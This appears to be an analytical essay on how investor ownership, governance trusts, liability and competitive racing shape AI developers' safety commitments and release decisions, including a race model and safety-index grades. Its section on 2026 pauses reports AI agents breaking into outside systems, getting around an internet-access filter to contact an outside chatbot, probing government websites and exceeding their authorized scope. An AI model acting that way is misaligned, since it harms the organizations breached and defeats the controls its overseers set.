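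Anthropic's trust may have less power than the table suggests. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as able to block company decisions, but it can do so only by choosing directors who will block them. It may also need a nominating committee's consent to fill one of its four seats, and HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the founders are likely to control that committee. The board has a safety and risk committee with two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to the Reuters article *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), republished in Hong Kong's The Standard.

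It is unclear whether anyone below Google DeepMind's top executives can halt a release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers, recommends that Google name a body with that power. It also recommends that OpenAI stop letting its leaders overrule the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that reviews dangerous capabilities.

Governments can stop a release too. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department cited national security and used its power over exports to order Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, a safeguarded successor to its Mythos model. The order came within days of Fable 5's public release. The restrictions ended on 30 June, about two and a half weeks later, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Hiscott and colleagues report that OpenAI then limited its next model, GPT-5.6, to "trusted partners" at the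 government's request before releasing it to everyone on 9 July.

No investor is known to have direct power over releases at any of these companies. Investors influence the people who do, mainly by deciding whether to supply more money. Fried and Reiter cite the legal scholar Gad Weiss, who argues that venture firms can use staged funding to pressure a company to make safety a lower priority. Venture firms are under pressure too, because they have promised their limited partners cash after years of small payouts. Axios warns that the partners could lose patience even if the investments expected to be huge successes turn out to be moderate ones.

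Capital also changes what people other than investors want. OpenAI's employees had shares to lose when they signed their letter in 2023, and Anthropic owes its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars. These interests can push a chief executive to release models faster even if no investor asks.

### One release, two calculations

In this invented example, a developer worth $1 trillion has a new model ready. Releasing it now instead of testing it for a few more months would gain the company $2 billion. It would also add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that wipes out the company and costs everyone else $10 trillion.

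| | Gain from releasing now | Loss if the disaster happens | Average loss from the added risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | $2 billion | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $1 billion better off |
| Society, including investors | $2 billion | $11 trillion | $11 billion | $9 billion worse off |

The investors here have correctly counted the risk to their own money, and they would refuse the release if it added more than 0.2 points to the chance of disaster. For society, the limit is about 0.018 points. If the added risk falls between those limits, directors who serve only investors will release a model that society as a whole would want them to hold back.

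The example leaves out what the model is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. If that came to more than $9 billion, for instance because the model sped up a cure, an early release would be good for society as well.

An investor who also owns shares in rivals would calculate differently. Suppose a fund holds 1% of the developer and 1% of each competitor, and $1.5 billion of the $2 billion gain is business taken from those competitors. The fund gains only 1% of the remaining $500 million, or $5 million. Its average loss is 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million, so it should prefer to wait. At least 95 investors own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic and could have a similar interest in waiting.

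If the fund also owns 1% of every other listed company, the case for waiting is much stronger. Suppose those companies would suffer $6 trillion of the outside damage. The fund's average loss rises to $70 million, and its gain is still $5 million unless the new model also makes the other companies more profitable. Together, they would have to gain $6.5 billion for the fund to break even.

Pension funds and index funds own shares across most of the economy, so their interests may be closer to the public's than a founder's are. But they have little say where founders control the votes, as they do at Anthropic. Founder control protects a mission from impatient investors, but it also keeps cautious investors from restraining managers.

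### A model of the race

The example treats the developer as if it were alone. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model what happens when several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. (The journal *AI & Society* published a version in 2016.)

Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, there is an 80% chance that its AI works and a 20% chance of disaster.

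A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The model looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest version, nobody knows any team's capability. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and each of those wins is now slightly more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

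*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, that chance is 80%.

Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when each team knows only its own capability and when it knows everyone's. The table applies their formulas with *μ* set at 2, so teams' capabilities can differ by up to twice what a team gains by dropping all its precautions.

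| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always makes a disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. Adding teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner is then likely to be very capable and to have little need for shortcuts. The risk also falls as capability matters more to winning (a larger *μ*), since cutting safety then helps less.

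In the model, the race becomes more dangerous when developers know each other's capabilities. If all capabilities are public, the leader always wins, and it chooses only as much safety as its lead allows. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3. Anthropic's policy, which now promises a pause only if the company has a significant lead, follows nearly the same logic.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model has one race, one winner and one choice about safety, and it assumes that precautions only slow a team down. It leaves out customers, regulators and investors, but it helps show what investors could change.

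Outside investors could change a developer's enmity, meaning how bad it would be for the developer if a rival won. An investor who owns shares in only one developer, and whose stake would be worthless if a rival won, has an enmity of 1. An investor with equal stakes in every developer has an enmity near 0, as does a member of the public who only wants the technology to be safe. Founders and employees, who make the decisions, are closer to 1 because most of their wealth is in one company.

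Investors also affect how many teams compete and how far apart they are. Without outside money, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could not have stayed at the frontier for long. In this model, if investors fund the second-placed team until the leader's advantage falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the leader's safety also falls to 0.1. Funding only the leader would make the race safer in the model, but it would also leave one company in control of the technology.

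Fundraising makes capabilities more public too. Developers publish test scores and sales figures partly to impress investors, and rivals read them.

### Google and Meta without venture investors

If venture investors were the main cause of weaker safety commitments, developers that don't need venture money, such as Google and Meta, should have kept stronger ones. Both companies pay for AI largely from advertising profits.

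The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger limit. Some made a pause depend on what competitors did. All four also gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put a lasting alternative in place.

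This is fairly good evidence that competition matters more than the source of a company's money. But Google and Meta also have stockholders who expect growth and can sell their shares, even though founders hold much of the voting power at both companies. Outside capital also partly creates the competition. Microsoft's billions helped OpenAI build ChatGPT, and ChatGPT's success drew DeepMind closer to Google's business. Investors may therefore have weakened safety at Google without owning any part of DeepMind.

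Stockholders can also want more caution than a company's founder does, as some did at Meta. Activist stockholders tried for years to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and Meta resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

### Computing and silence at OpenAI

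In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for processors and that the team never got close to the 20% share of computing power it had been promised. After dissolving the team that was supposed to receive the computing power, OpenAI could no longer argue that it still had three years to deliver it.

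The promise would have become less important even if OpenAI had kept it. It covered a fifth of the computing OpenAI had in mid-2023. If the company's computing then tripled, that amount would have been less than 7% of the new total. Nobody outside OpenAI could enforce the promise, and any processor the team used was unavailable for training or running products.

In the second case, Vox reported in May 2024 that people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that he was embarrassed by the clause, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents signed by executives, including Altman. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises.

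No investor is known to have asked for the clause, but investors' money made it powerful. An employee with $1 million of shares when the company was worth $80 billion would have about $10.6 million at a valuation of $852 billion, ignoring dilution. Each new round would have increased the amount an employee could lose by speaking out. This affects releases because directors, regulators and journalists often learn about a skipped test only from someone who worked at the company.

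Such agreements are not unique to companies that pay their staff in private shares. The index criticizes Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, and its reviewers thought this undermined a reasonable whistleblowing policy.

### Safety grades by type of owner

Seven outside researchers graded the nine developers in the index on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Scores run from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table sorts the developers by ownership, which the index does not do.

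| Type of owner | Developers and scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Outside investors and a mission guardian | Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 | 2.47 |
| Part of a large established technology company | Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32, Alibaba Cloud 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Other developers without a guardian | Z.ai 0.88, xAI 0.65, DeepSeek 0.47, Mistral 0.33 | 0.58 |

The two companies with guardians rank highest, even though both depend heavily on outside capital. The guardians do not deserve all the credit. Company structure is one of the indicators, so having a guardian directly raises a company's grade. Both companies were also founded by people who worried about AI and who might have published more about safety whatever the company's legal form.

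The index also rewards disclosure, so a company that is careful but says little would score badly. The five developers that answered its survey have the five highest scores. NDTV reports that Mistral, which came last, called the framework unsuited to its open models, which anyone can download and change.

Scores also vary widely within a group. Google DeepMind's score was more than twice Alibaba Cloud's but only slightly below OpenAI's. Ownership may help explain which companies publish longer safety policies, but the reviewers gave no developer more than a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI at least as capable as people.

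The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, so it is not a neutral observer. But it criticized xAI even though the company's owner had been one of the institute's major donors. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure that linked a worrying test result to a decision about release.

### The pauses of 2026

The index came out in July, just before developers had to decide whether to stop some of their work, and three of them stopped at least part of it.

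| Developer | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest planned run |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training exercises | Several weeks for the training |
| Meta, announced in September | A Muse model | Not stated |
| OpenAI, September | Most work with its most capable models that involved the use of tools | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
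| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date |

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), the pause covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) meant for deployment. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began to release GPT-6 Astra six days later. The company may have lost some research time, but the pause did not keep its most important product off the market for long.

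On 20 September an agent in another training run got around a filter on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a wider pause, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), but the Associated Press linked that pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. The wider pause came only 23 days after the largest run resumed, and the safeguards added during the first pause had not been enough.

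OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company giving up a product. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model's October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI was trying to raise money at the time. If the release would have raised OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $50 billion by 5%, each month of delay cost the company roughly $210 million in sales.

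The true cost may have been higher. OpenAI's sales stalled that autumn, and investors valued it at less than it had hoped. But Anthropic launched a strong competitor in September and OpenAI was already losing money quickly, so nobody can tell from these figures how much the missing model contributed.

Investors may have preferred the delay. If an agent broke into another company's systems, OpenAI could face lawsuits and lose business customers, so a release might have cost it more than $210 million a month.

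After disclosing that its models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests, Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026). The company kept selling its existing models and released a new one, Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September. Less than three months later it completed the largest stock market listing on record, so the pause did not visibly deter investors.

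Meta's delay of its Muse AI launch is a useful comparison because the company does not depend on venture capital. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg cited the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need to slow down generally. Meta's profits made it easier to wait, but OpenAI also waited while it was losing money.

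No authority is known to have ordered any of these pauses, so they were legally voluntary. All of OpenAI's and Anthropic's followed incidents that would have been embarrassing and possibly expensive to repeat. They are good evidence that a developer with outside investors will stop some work after its own systems have caused trouble, but weaker evidence that it would stop because of a danger that had not yet appeared, which the original promises to pause were meant to address.

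None of these pauses lasted long enough to test whether investors would keep paying. A developer with $15 billion in cash and losses of $3.75 billion a month could survive a two-month pause without new money, but a six-month pause would force it to raise more while it had nothing new to offer. Investors could then set the terms on which it restarted.

### When investors reward caution

Anthropic told investors in a filing quoted by The Straits Times that it has a culture in which "frontier AI capability and safety are mutually reinforcing". There is some truth to this. A bank won't let a model handle payments if it sometimes ignores instructions, so research that makes models obey their users also makes them easier to sell. Anthropic has the highest grade in the index and, after its listing, a higher valuation than OpenAI.

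Revenue can also pay for safety research on a scale donors can't match. One percent of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter sales is about $680 million, roughly 19 times what LawZero had raised from donors by August 2025. Large companies also have the models that researchers need to study. A developer that refused outside capital might avoid commercial pressure on its motives but have no models dangerous enough for useful safety research.

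But customers pay mainly to avoid harm to themselves. A software company will pay more for an agent that doesn't delete its files. It has much less reason to pay for a lower chance that a stranger uses the same model to design a pathogen, because almost all of that harm would fall on other people. Investors who reward reliability therefore reduce the risk to customers more than the risk to everyone else.

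Competition may weaken even the first incentive. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, points out in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that leading models have become more careful about dangerous questions. She asks whether their developers will reconsider those limits as they lose customers to Chinese models that answer more freely. Revenue lets developers afford safety research but doesn't require them to fund it, as OpenAI's promise of computing power showed.

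### Making the developer pay

The simplest remedy for harm to outsiders is to make the company pay for it. Suppose an early release brings in $2 billion but carries a 20% chance of a $20 billion accident that the company would survive. If courts reliably made the company pay, its expected loss would be $4 billion, twice what the release brings in, and investors would want to wait. Meta's settlement shows that such sums are possible. Families are also bringing more wrongful-death cases against AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, over chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide.

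In the trillion-dollar example, investors would still gain $1 billion on average from releasing the model even if the company were liable for the disaster. The disaster would wipe out the company anyway, so victims would have nothing to collect from it, and the law normally protects stockholders' other property.

A government could require insurance before a release. A fair premium for a 0.1-percentage-point risk of $10 trillion in damage would be $10 billion, five times the company's gain, so it would wait. But no insurer could pay a $10 trillion claim, and no insurer knows the probability. Compulsory insurance would work better for accidents that cause perhaps tens of billions of dollars in damage. For anything larger, the state has to prevent the disaster because nobody can compensate for it.

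### Evaluators with access but no veto

Outside evaluators could tell directors and the public what a developer's staff may be afraid to say. Anthropic has accepted evaluators inside the company whether or not its rivals do. The index praises Anthropic's commitment to third-party audits but finds that developers' safety policies sometimes lack truly independent audits, numerical limits and a clear decision-maker.

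An evaluator who depends on the company for access and fees has a reason to judge it leniently. A regulator could reduce that problem by choosing the evaluators and charging every developer for the cost. The regulator would also have to decide what happens after a bad result, because an evaluator without a veto must rely on directors to act or on the public to find out in time.

The race model suggests that evaluators should be careful about what they publish. Reports that rank developers by capability could encourage the one in second place to cut its precautions. Reports on whether each company kept its safety promises would be more useful, because developers could then agree to slow down together and check that nobody was cheating. Armstrong and his co-authors mention agreements, merging teams and building trust as ways to escape the equilibrium.

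### Charter conditions a court could apply

A judge would have little basis for deciding whether a company has followed a mission to benefit humanity. Eldar and Ørberg wrote for Bloomberg Government that "beneficial AI" is not a precise operational standard and that directors have wide discretion over how commercial activity serves it. Directors can also justify a profitable release by pointing to the OpenAI Foundation's promise of $25 billion for health and for making society more resilient to AI.

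The law of public benefit corporations mostly protects directors who want to be cautious. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Boston 25 News the example of Twitter. Elon Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that refusing it would have breached their duty to stockholders, even if they had distrusted him as an owner. Directors of a benefit corporation would have been allowed, but not required, to refuse.

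A stronger condition would name an event and a consequence. For example, a charter could forbid the release of a model without a safety committee's written consent if an outside evaluator had found that the model could break into a protected network without human help. A judge would then have to decide only whether the evaluator had made the finding and whether the committee had consented in writing, rather than what is good for humanity. The charter would also need to give someone other than a stockholder the right to go to court, or rely on a law that does.

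OpenAI's rule that directors may consider only the mission on safety issues is a partial safeguard, but it sets no limit that a model must not cross. The rule may also change. Fried told Fortune that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement because the company's structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation.

Investors might accept a precise condition more easily than a vague one, because they could estimate its cost before buying shares. The greater difficulty is that any fixed test becomes outdated, and anyone allowed to update it could also weaken it. A charter could let the evaluator tighten the limit on its own but require a public hearing before anyone loosened it.

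Such a condition still binds only the company that adopts it. Fried and Reiter warn regulators not to count on most firms to install guardians voluntarily, and regulators probably can't count on most firms to adopt strict limits on release either. A law could apply the same limit to every developer in a country, so that none would lose customers to a less careful domestic rival. Limiting rivals elsewhere would require an agreement between governments. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all said they could support a joint pause, but the Future of Life Institute notes that their proposals do not define what would start it, what would end it, or who would decide.
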